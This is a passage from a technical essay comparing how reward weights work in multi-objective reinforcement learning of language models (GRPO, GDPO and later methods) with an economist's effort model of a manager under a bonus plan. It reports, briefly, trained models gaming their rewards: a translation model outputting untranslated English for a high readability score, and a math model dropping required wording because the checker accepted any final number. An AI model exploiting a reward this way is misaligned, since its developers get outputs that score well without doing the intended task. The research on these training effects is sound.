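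A heavier weight has limited effect on a reward term that the policy rarely earns. Suppose a policy solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, and training samples 16 answers to each problem. About 98% of the groups of 16 will contain no right answer, and in those groups the weight on correctness makes no difference. By contrast, a manager who has never met a target can still read in the bonus plan what meeting it pays, and work towards it.

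### Normalizing the group

GRPO complicates this further because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's weighted totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how reward terms share the resulting advantage. When the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two such terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, even though the developer weighted them equally.

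In a bonus plan, noise leaves the manager's efforts unchanged at given weights, but in GRPO a noisier term takes up more of the advantage. Noise unrelated to the output averages out over many samples, but it also increases the standard deviation in the denominator, which shrinks the contribution of everything else. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a small problem with 50 options and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though all three rewards were highest on average for the same option.

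Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, and rewarded it for the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model returned plain English, which contains no difficult Japanese words, and got 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the researchers normalized each score separately. Readability did not have a heavier weight than accuracy, but its scores varied more throughout a run with another model in which they tracked the variation.

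Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify a further problem with dividing the total. Suppose training samples two outputs for a prompt, and two equally weighted terms each score an output 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, each is 0.5 from the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.7071 with n − 1 in the denominator, gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. Totals of 1 and 2 also give these advantages, while equal totals give two zeros. So when one output satisfies neither term, the other gets the same reinforcement whether it satisfies one term or both.

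With only two outputs, then, a weight matters only if it changes which output has the higher total. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.3, and one answer is right but too long while the other is wrong but short enough. Raising the weight on length from 0.1 to 0.29 has no effect on the step, but raising it from 0.29 to 0.31 reverses the step. These jumps are smaller in larger groups, because the totals form more varied patterns. The manager's response has no such jumps, and she would work harder for a bonus of 2 than for a bonus of 1.

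The method that Liu and colleagues propose, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), standardizes each term on its own before adding the terms up:

A_j = Σ w_k (r_k,j − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k),

where A_j is the advantage of output j, r_k,j is its score on term k, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the steps larger. In the two-output example, before that last rescaling, an output that satisfies both terms now has an advantage of 1.4142 over one that satisfies neither, and an output that satisfies one term still has 0.7071. Ichihara and colleagues had already normalized terms separately, without the rescaling across the batch.

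Under separate normalization, a point on term k is worth w_k/std(r_k), so its value changes from one prompt to the next even when the weight stays fixed. For the assistant's four answers, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 make a point of correctness worth about one and a half times as much as a point of brevity, rather than three times as much. Some developers build the division by standard deviation into the weights themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, set each weight to one over the term's standard deviation, measured on a small part of the training data, and then doubled the weight on covering the right topics to emphasize it. If the topic scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the length scores had one of 0.2, the ratio of the final weights would be eight to one for an intended emphasis of two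 to one.

The choice of normalization can decide whether a model learns a term at all. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs of each method, the model used the correct format 76.3% of the time with GRPO, 80.7% with GDPO, and 0% with a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The division amplifies the signal from prompts on which correctness scores agree and only format varies, which may be how the model learned the format under ordinary GRPO. The larger range of the correctness reward can't fully explain the 0% result, since ordinary GRPO used the same rewards and dividing the total by a single number doesn't change each term's share of it.

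### Easy terms and hard terms

Liu and colleagues also directly tested the effect of changing a weight. Their models solved competition mathematics problems, earning one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was 0 or 1. Training lasted 500 steps, with 16 answers sampled per problem.

The first runs used equal weights and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With both GRPO and GDPO, the model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On AIME, a selective American mathematics exam, the original model got 29.8% of its answers right but went over the length limit 91.5% of the time. After training with GDPO, accuracy was 29.4% and the violation rate was 6.5%, compared with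 23.1% accuracy and a 10.8% violation rate after GRPO.

The next experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, kept the weight on correctness at 1, and lowered the weight on length. The table gives the AIME results.

| Weight on length | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
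| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before training, this model was right 55.4% of the time and over the length limit 85.6% of the time. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the number of violations after training, which was slightly lower at 0.5 than at 0.75. Violations clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25, and even then training removed almost all of the original ones. With GDPO, a quarter of the weight still produced about 96% of the reduction seen at full weight, whereas in the simplest version of the effort model it would produce a quarter of the effort.

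The accuracy results are less clear. Under GRPO, accuracy rose with each reduction in the length weight, by 3.1 percentage points in total, as the premise would predict. But this AIME set has only 30 problems, and average accuracy across the paper's five mathematics tests changed by at most one point. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one term is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. Their data support the more limited claim that moderate changes in weight have little effect.

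Larger changes can have a clear effect. In a separate coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added a reward for programs that run without errors, which amounts to raising its weight from zero. Under GDPO, the rate of faulty programs fell on all four test sets, including a drop from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. The share of test cases passed hardly changed on CodeContests but fell by 3.3 percentage points on another set.

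Other researchers have had less success with GDPO. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with equal weights on accuracy and a length limit. With GDPO, the model's answers met the limit 97.8% of the time, but average accuracy fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4%. A version with separate normalization but without the rescaling across the batch reached 38.8% accuracy. Since both versions used the same weights, the collapse probably has more to do with unstable training than with priorities. Jiang and colleagues also moved the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9, with the remainder on length, and report that GDPO's results fluctuated "incoherently". They were promoting a rival method, so their runs of GDPO deserve some caution, but they show that the same weights can produce very different behaviour.

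### The capped bonus

A defender of the effort model could reasonably reply to the length experiment that managers favour easy measures too. If a point of customer satisfaction takes much less effort than a point of profit, a manager may raise satisfaction more than profit even when satisfaction pays less per point. The length reward also has a maximum, since any answer within the limit earns 1, however short it is. Similarly, a manager whose bonus is capped stops working for it once she reaches the cap.

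Together these two facts can reproduce the flat part of the table. Suppose that effort e on length costs 0.15e², so that its marginal cost is 0.3e, and that the bonus stops growing at e = 1. Without this cap, the manager would choose an effort of 3.3 at a weight of 1, 2.5 at 0.75, and about 1.7 at 0.5. With the cap, she chooses 1 in all three cases. At a weight of 0.25 she chooses 0.83, which is below the cap, so the weight now affects her effort. The flat response to moderate changes is therefore evidence only against the version of the effort model in which effort rises smoothly with the weight and no measure has a ceiling.

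The effort model has more trouble explaining the difference between algorithms. The GRPO and GDPO runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the same rewards at the same weights, but their AIME accuracy differed by more than six points. In the effort model, both runs have the same bonus plan. A defender of the effort model could assign the two algorithms different cost functions, but C(e) would then describe how an algorithm rescales scores rather than how hard the tasks are.

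The effort model also has trouble explaining the order of events. Its manager makes a single choice with the whole plan in view. In the training runs, correctness fell while the model being trained was learning to keep its answers short, and under GDPO it recovered afterwards. Extending the effort model to many periods might allow for a manager who collects the easy bonus first. She would then move on because she could earn no more from the capped bonus, but in training that shift need not happen.

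### Terms that are nearly mastered

If a policy meets the length limit 99% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one that breaks it. Suppose a group has exactly one such answer, and it is among the group's eight correct answers. GDPO gives it a standardized score of −3.75 for length and +0.97 for correctness. At equal weights, and before the rescaling across the batch, its advantage is −2.78, so training pushes strongly against a correct answer because of a term that the policy almost always satisfies. GRPO would give the same answer an advantage of about −0.85. A manager whose customer bonus is nearly at its cap has little more to gain from it, but normalizing each term separately makes the rare remaining failures count for more.

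He, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *SAW*. Models master reward terms at different times, and under GDPO each of n equally weighted terms keeps its 1/n share of the advantage even when its remaining variation is mostly noise. Under GRPO, the same noise enters the total reward. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then and rose later. Ackermann and colleagues saw the reverse when they rewarded correctness and format together, so the order of learning depends on the model and the scoring as well as on the kind of term.

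He and colleagues proposed stage-aware weighting (SAW), which resets the weights at every step in proportion to each term's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). For a term that scores 0 or 1, the coefficient is 3 when 10% of outputs succeed, 1 when half succeed, and one third when 90% succeed. The method therefore moves weight from mastered terms to unmastered ones. In the tool-calling runs, the format reward rose sooner, but the final gains were small. Accuracy under GRPO went from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The coefficient depends on where a scale starts, so a reward that runs from −3 to 3 must be shifted before the method can use it.

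In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure more directly how much room a term has left. They compute s_k, the term's average score in the batch as a fraction of its possible range, and replace its weight with

w_k(1 − s_k)^γ,

where γ sets how sharply the weight declines. With γ = 1, a length term at 98% of its range and a correctness term at 40% start from equal weights and end up at one to thirty. This can change which answers training reinforces. Wang and colleagues prove that if an answer does well on the more saturated of two terms and badly on the other, and its total advantage is positive without the discount, then raising γ far enough makes the advantage negative.

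They compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers and for short ones. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and average answer length.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 40.0% | 508 |
| Stage-aware weighting | 47.4% | 855 |
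| Saturation-aware weighting, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The two methods that shift weight away from mastered terms kept accuracy near or above its original level, but produced much longer answers than GDPO. Results varied by about two points between training runs, so neither method is clearly better than the other. In 15 separate comparisons with GDPO, Wang and colleagues found that saturation-aware weighting had higher accuracy in 12 and more length violations in 10, though the violation rate never exceeded 1.7%. They also point out that a term below its maximum score may not be able to improve further. If some problems are too hard for the model, the correctness term will look unsaturated for the whole run and keep its large weight.

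Jiang and colleagues instead multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its term in the group, then apply the new weights to separately normalized scores. The standard deviations cancel, so on any single prompt the method ranks the answers in the same order as GRPO. It differs from GRPO only in the size of the step each prompt produces, which is smaller when the terms conflict. In their own tests, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods that trained on both terms, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it was less accurate than GDPO.

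Another approach derives the weights from the gradients themselves. In one run in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing, because the model learned conciseness quickly and accuracy slowly. Computing the extra gradients slows training. He et al. found that this method made a training step 159% to 189% longer, while their own method made it less than 3% longer.

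All these methods change the effective weights during the run. A developer can still set a fixed priority for each term, which stage-aware weighting multiplies by its own factor, but that priority no longer determines how much the term counts at a given step.

### Rewards with conditions

Instead of adjusting the weight, a developer can change when an answer earns the easy reward. In a further test, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were both short enough and correct. Under the original scheme with equal weights, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both score 1. With the added condition, the long correct answer still scores 1 but the short wrong one scores 0, however heavily the developer weights length.

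For GDPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training. Length violations also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but on MATH, an easier test, they rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. The form of the reward helps explain why violations rose more on AIME. If the policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, and a fraction s of its correct answers are short enough, the expected length reward is ps. The gain from raising s is therefore proportional to p, so the policy gains less from shortening its answers on hard problems than on easy ones.

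Liu and colleagues write that the condition forces the model to maximize the prioritized reward first, but this claim is too strong. Suppose that on some problem a policy can reason at length and be right 60% of the time, or keep within the limit and be right 40% of the time. With a weight of 1 on correctness, the original length reward favours the short approach once its weight exceeds 0.2. With the condition, the weight has to exceed 0.5. The condition therefore raises the weight needed to make the model trade accuracy for brevity, but a large enough weight still produces that trade.

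The condition also made the weight on length more effective, though violations did not always change smoothly with the weight. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, AIME violations under GRPO rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%. Under GDPO, they rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then stayed between 32% and 33%.

An employer can use the same device in a bonus plan by paying the manager her customer bonus only if profit reaches a certain level. The effort model can handle this, although the bonus is no longer a simple weighted sum. Profit becomes more valuable to the manager because reaching that level also secures the customer bonus. Similarly, a conditional length reward raises the total reward for a correct answer that is short enough. But a manager who sees no chance of reaching the profit level has no reason to work for the customer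 bonus, and likewise a problem that the policy never solves does not train it to give shorter answers.

But a hurdle usually applies to a whole year's results. Once the manager is sure of clearing it, she can spend the remaining months on her customers, and if she is just short of it in December, she has a strong reason to close one more sale. The conditional reward applies to each answer separately, so a policy that has solved a hundred problems still gets nothing for a short wrong answer to the next one, and nothing extra if that answer is almost right.

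## Reward terms that interact or conflict

A conditional reward deliberately links two terms, but terms also affect one another without such a link. The managerial model allows for this only through the cost of effort, though that cost can cover more than it first appears to.

### Substitutes and complements

The tired manager's tasks were substitutes, since work on one made work on the other harder. Economists also allow for complements, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* describes as tasks where effort on one makes additional effort on the other easier.

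Suppose the manager's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + 0.5e₁e₂ and the company pays 1 for each point on either task. Her first-order conditions are e₁ + 0.5e₂ = 1 and e₂ + 0.5e₁ = 1, so she puts about 0.67 into each task. If the company paid only for the first task, she would put 1 into it and nothing into the second. If the sign of the last cost term is reversed, the tasks become complements, and she puts 2 into each when both are paid. When only the first is paid, she puts about 1.33 into it and still puts about 0.67 into the second, because that work makes the first task easier. *Three connected problems* (2024) studies a multitask model with a large number of interdependent tasks and finds that the employer gains from positive interdependence and loses from negative interdependence.

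The model can also describe measures that conflict for reasons other than fatigue. A manager who cuts support staff may raise profit and lower customer satisfaction, however fresh she feels. Suppose each unit of effort on profit, e₂, takes half a point off satisfaction, so that her expected scores are q₁ = e₁ − 0.5e₂ and q₂ = e₂, and suppose her cost is simply ½e₁² + ½e₂². Written in terms of the scores, the same cost is

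½q₁² + 0.5q₁q₂ + 0.625q₂².

The cross term is the same as the tired manager's. An economist who sees only the scores cannot tell conflicting results from fatigue. The effort model can therefore represent a good deal of conflict between reward terms, as long as a fixed cost function describes that conflict.

### Why reward terms interact

Sometimes no output can satisfy two reward terms at once. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a model to summarize news articles, with rewards that included coverage, faithfulness and conciseness. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, which is too short to cover an article whatever algorithm the developer uses. Faithfulness rose, and coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

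Two reward terms may also conflict because they change the same parameters. For example, an update that shortens a model's emails may also shorten its mathematical proofs, even though the two tasks don't compete for effort.

Third, reward terms can interact because the qualities they reward are correlated in the outputs the policy samples. If the policy's right answers tend to be long, reinforcing short answers will reinforce wrong ones, even though the policy could learn to give short right answers.

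Interaction between reward terms can also help. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without an answer key, instead rewarding agreement among a model's sampled answers and its confidence in each token. Trained on agreement alone, the model gave longer and more random answers. Trained on confidence alone, it collapsed into templates of about 100 tokens. After extended training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with either of two single-signal methods scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, while one trained on both rewards kept about 89% of its peak accuracy. Training on both rewards also required an extra penalty on a small set of tokens, and broke down around step 240 without it. The two rewards work somewhat like complements, probably because each penalizes a failure that the other permits.

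### Conflicting gradients

Write g_k for ∇E[r_k], the gradient of the average score on term k. A training step on the weighted sum moves the parameters by η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂), where η is the step size. For a small step, the change in the first term is the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

ΔE[r₁] ≈ η(w₁‖g₁‖² + w₂ g₁·g₂).

The first part is never negative. The second part is negative whenever the gradients conflict, and it can outweigh the first.

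Suppose the model has two parameters, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Then ‖g₁‖² = 1 and g₁·g₂ = −2. With both weights at 1, the first term falls by η even though the developer rewards it. The second term rises by 3η, so the sum rises by 2η. The first term stops falling only when w₁ is at least twice w₂.

This conflict need not last. A step in the direction (1, 3) would raise both terms by the same amount. To first order, some small step improves both terms unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one gradient is zero. If the parameters can move freely, every policy on the Pareto front, where raising one term must lower another, meets one of these conditions. The policy in the example meets neither, so it does not yet face an unavoidable trade-off. Liu and colleagues' length experiment may have involved a similar temporary conflict, since correctness under GDPO fell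 and then recovered.

Effort on a rewarded task can also decline in the effort model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor would neglect courtesy for a larger bonus on speed even if courtesy earned him a little. But his cost function stays the same while he chooses how to divide his effort. In training, the dot product of the two terms' gradients, g₁·g₂, depends on the current parameters, so the terms can conflict at one step and help each other a hundred steps later.

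Lu and Jiang derive a similar formula from the outputs instead of the parameters. If a step could adjust the probability of each output freely, then for two terms their result becomes

ΔE[r₁] ≈ η(w₁Var(r₁) + w₂Cov(r₁, r₂)).

For the invented assistant's four answers, the variance of correctness is 0.25 and its covariance with brevity is −0.05, so a training step would raise average correctness unless brevity had more than five times the weight of correctness. The covariance also changes as the policy learns to sample different answers. Lu and Jiang note that its sign can flip during training, even for objectives that need not conflict on the Pareto front.

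### How much harm the conflicts do

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods of combining reward terms, and one of their own, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They counted a run as suffering interference if one term fell well below its peak while another improved. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, 18 of them on two versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy was always the term that fell. When they trained the base version on accuracy alone, its accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they used the plain weighted sum. But on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained by the same procedure, eight of the ten methods improved all three terms. The conflict therefore depends on the model as well as on the terms, just as the same two tasks might be more compatible for one manager than for another.

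Lu and Jiang's covariance formula explains only part of this. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total score on about 42% of prompts, and it declined, as the formula predicts. In the mathematics runs, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts, but it still fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang say the formula does not account for this drop because it describes one step at a time and cannot predict where a long run will end.

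Other researchers disagree about how much gradients conflict in reinforcement learning, but they compare gradients from different tasks or roles, not from reward terms scored on the same output. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that the gradients of different tasks are nearly at right angles in reinforcement learning and interfere far more in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers. It attributes the difference partly to the baseline that reinforcement learning subtracts from the reward. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) finds that the gradients for chat and mathematics conflict, more in some parts of the network than in others. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), one network both retrieves information for database queries and writes the queries, and the gradients for the two roles conflict frequently throughout training.

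These findings may be more compatible than they look. *ACE-SQL* counts a conflict whenever the cosine of the angle between two gradients is below zero, however slightly. In the formula above, a cosine of −0.01 makes the first term fall only if the second term's weighted gradient is more than 100 times as long as the first's. Frequent conflicts could therefore do little damage. They do seem to have done damage in *ACE-SQL*, though, which reports that simply adding the two gradients can weaken both abilities.

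### Correcting the gradients

Several methods change the gradients before adding them. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. When g₁·g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

does the same to g₂ with the roles reversed, and adds the results. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, use this rule when two terms have equal standing. When one term has priority, they leave its gradient alone and correct only the other one. The table applies these rules to g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1), with the changes in units of η.

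| Step | Change in term 1 | Change in term 2 | Same as weights of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −1 | +3 | 1 and 1 |
| Double weight on term 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 and 1 |
| PCGrad | +0.2 | +1 | 3 and 1.4 |
| Priority to term 1 | +1 | −1 | 3 and 1 |

PCGrad finds a step that improves both terms. Giving priority to term 1 fully protects it but disadvantages term 2. The last column shows that each correction amounts to choosing weights for that step, and the algorithm chooses again at the next step. A correction can therefore override the developer's priorities. Here, PCGrad turns equal weights into a ratio of more than two to one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tries to avoid this with a method that limits the correction to respect the developer's weights. It proves that the method converges to points where no small step improves every objective.

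Because a correction is a change of weights, a good set of fixed weights might do as well. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) argues that it would, and that comparing a new method with badly tuned weights can create an illusion of progress. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) cites work by Vandenhende and colleagues, who concluded that avoiding competition between gradients can even make performance worse. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) tested the idea directly by taking the weights that specialized optimizers had produced, holding them fixed, and training again. The results were competitive, perhaps because the optimizers' weights settle to constant values late in training, though in one configuration they varied widely.

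*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that gradient-based methods need a lot of memory, and *AutoScale* (2025) notes that searching for good fixed weights usually takes several training runs.

Most of the critics' evidence comes from supervised learning, so it may not apply to reward terms. Lu and Jiang's tests suggest that some of it does. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy under the plain weighted sum ended 14 percentage points below its peak. Under MGDA, which combines the gradients to improve every term, it ended 42 points below. Lu and Jiang's own method doesn't change the gradients, but raises a term's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. At its strongest setting, the method reduced the average drop in accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points by raising the weight on accuracy to 74% of the total.

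Fang and colleagues report better results for gradient correction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless, and separately to give correct, short answers to mathematical problems. In the first setting, their method had the highest average score on both terms, by more than 0.4 points each. In the second, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, 66.7%, but its answers were longer, averaging 4,613 tokens on problems from the AIME exam, while GRPO, GDPO and a related method all averaged below 2,600. Fang and colleagues also compared each correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers, which resembles the conditional rewards described earlier, so the gain in accuracy may not come from gradient correction alone.

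Even in the first setting, most of the improvement came from steps on which the gradients did not conflict. On those steps, the method reduces the imbalance between long and short gradients. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, the method can move the ratio of their contributions from 9:1 towards 3:1. This supports the critics' view that much of the benefit comes from better weighting. The method beat GRPO and GDPO, but that doesn't show that gradient correction would beat carefully tuned fixed weights.

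### Separating the terms

Another way to reduce interference is to avoid applying every term to the whole answer. *GD²PO* (2026) argues that terms can still conflict under GDPO because it adds their normalized scores into one number per output. With equal weights, an answer that scores +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety totals zero, so it contributes nothing to the training step. The method in *GD²PO* filters out such conflicting signals.

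*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by dividing the credit within an answer. If a model writes a well-formed database query but names the table "telefone" instead of "phone", GRPO and GDPO give every token in the answer the same advantage. The tags that open and close the answer are therefore penalized for the wrong table name, which also gets credit for the good formatting. A manager who loses a sale, by contrast, usually has some idea which of her actions lost it.

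Their method, MRTPO, finds the relevant tokens by running the finished answer through the model again. For each reward, it adds to the prompt the information on which the scoring relies, such as the database's error message or the correct query, and records how the model would now predict each token. It then repeats this without the information for that one reward. If the predictions at a token differ a lot between the two runs, the token is relevant to that reward. Each reward's advantage is then multiplied at each token by

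(1 − β) + β(q/q̄),

where q is the token's relevance, q̄ is the average relevance over the answer, and β (here unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how far credit follows relevance. With β at 0.5, a token four times as relevant as average has a multiplier of 2.5, and an irrelevant one has 0.5. The multipliers average 1, so the method moves credit around without changing the total for any reward.

MRTPO's gains over GDPO were modest. On writing database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. MRTPO also scored below GDPO on a few individual tests. It should help most when different tokens determine different reward terms, as with a query and its formatting tags, but it can do little when the same words make an answer both helpful and unsafe.

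Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, separate the terms by policy. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. The model generates each token by combining their predictions:

z = Σ α_k z_k⁺ − γz⁻.

Here z stands for the scores a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, and the coefficients satisfy Σα_k − γ = 1. A user can change the α's after training to get a different compromise without training again.

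This works in theory because the best policy under a KL penalty is exponential in the reward, so a sum of rewards becomes a product of policies, one for each reward. Without the negative policy, the product of perfectly trained policies would therefore be the policy that maximizes the corresponding weighted sum. Keeping the terms apart may help training reach that policy, but it can't remove a trade-off between outputs.

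In practice the policies aren't fully separate either, because they share one network and differ only in a learned prefix, a short sequence of numbers placed alongside the prompt. Liang and colleagues stop the negative policy from changing the shared network, but every positive policy still changes it, so the positive policies' gradients can still conflict. On science questions, one 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 62.7 overall with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO. Much of the gain came from formatting, since on the harder of the two tests the share of answers in the required format rose from 26% to 81% while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. With a stronger 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM beat the best alternative by only 0.6 points.

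### Correlated rewards and double counting

Terms that rise and fall together can change what the weights do, even though they don't conflict. Suppose a developer normalizes two rewards, gives them weights of 1 and 0.3, and adds them. If their correlation is 0.8, the covariance of the total with the first reward is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, and with the second it is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The total follows the two almost equally because the variation they share enters it through both terms.

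*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by breaking the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards and w is the list of weights, a weighted sum applies weights of Σ^½w to these components. In experiments on calling software tools, these effective weights differed in direction from the chosen weights by 9.6°, 16.0° and 20.7° with two, three and four rewards. With two rewards, an intended ratio of 2 to 1 became about 1.4 to 1. These figures apply to rewards normalized over a whole batch. The paper does not measure the angles for GDPO, which normalizes rewards within each prompt's group.

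Much of the correlation between the rewards came from the developers' own design. They made format and every other secondary reward conditional on earning some reward for accuracy. This condition protects accuracy, but it also makes the rewards overlap.

Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, removes the correlation before adding the rewards, a transformation called whitening. The chosen weights then apply to the uncorrelated components, but the resulting weight on an original reward can be negative. With two rewards of weights a > b > 0 and correlation ρ, this happens to the lighter reward exactly when

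ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the weight on the second normalized reward turns negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the normalized rewards become 2.94 and −2.01, so training discourages the second reward.

One experiment used WAS-PO to train a model on grade-school mathematics, with rewards for a right answer and for stating it in a set form. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86. The program that checked answers accepted the last number in a response, so the model could drop the required wording without losing accuracy. As it did so, the correlation between the rewards fell to about 0.41 by step 50. This was below the threshold for the penalty, but WAS-PO used a slow-moving average of past correlations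 and so continued to penalize the format.

In the tool-calling task with three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned nearly 4% more weighted reward than GDPO during training. But it was no more accurate on new prompts, and with four rewards it was about 3 percentage points less accurate. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend using it to improve accuracy on new prompts.

They also point out that whether correlation distorts the weights depends on what the weights are meant to apply to. If a developer values each point of each raw reward at its stated weight, the weighted sum of those rewards is already right. Whitening makes sense only if the weights are meant to apply to the separate components.

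A balanced scorecard can also count the same effort twice, much as a sum of overlapping reward terms would. Suppose a plan pays a manager 0.1 per point of customer satisfaction and 0.1 per point of repeat purchases, and each unit of effort on service raises both by a point. She earns 0.2 per unit, so if effort e costs her ½e², she puts in 0.2 units instead of the 0.1 she would choose if only one measure were paid. The double counting is a mistake if the company sees both measures as signs of good service, but not if it values satisfied customers and repeat sales separately. An employer who notices the mistake can halve the weights.

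Measures can also move together through luck, as when a strong economy lifts both profit and sales. This makes the manager's pay riskier without changing her efforts at given weights. The employer may use a negative weight to remove some of the risk, for example by subtracting part of the industry's average profit from her score. She can't lower the industry's profit, so she can't exploit the negative weight. In the mathematics run, however, the policy could easily lower the negatively weighted reward.

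## When one term is given up for another

A developer who puts weights on two conflicting terms usually hopes for a policy that does reasonably well on both. The effort model predicts this result as long as the manager puts some effort into every task (an interior solution). In a corner solution, at least one task gets no effort. Managers and AI systems can both reach corner solutions, but for different reasons, which affects the remedies.

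### Managers who drop a task

When the weight on profit rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the tired manager's effort on customers fell from 0.042 to 0.021. If the company raises the weight to 0.5, her effort on customers reaches zero. She is then working so hard on profit that the first unit of service would cost her 0.1, as much as it pays, and at any higher weight it would cost her more than it pays.

How soon this happens depends on how much work on one task tires her for the other. Her cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + γe₁e₂, where γ measures this effect and has been 0.2 so far. She works at both tasks only while the ratio of their weights is between γ and 1/γ. One weight can therefore be almost five times the other when γ is 0.2, but only about 11% larger when γ is 0.9. At γ = 1 the cost becomes ½(e₁ + e₂)², which depends only on total effort, and she works at both tasks only if the weights are equal.

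At γ = 1, with weights of 0.3 on profit and 0.1 on customers, the manager puts 0.3 units of effort into profit and none into customers. Raising the weight on customers to 0.29 changes nothing. Raising it to 0.31 makes her drop profit and put all her effort into customers.

Even a manager whose cost depends only on total effort will divide her attention if each task has diminishing returns. Suppose each score is the square root of the attention t she gives to the task. She then sets w₁/(2√t₁) equal to w₂/(2√t₂), so with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 she divides her attention nine to one.

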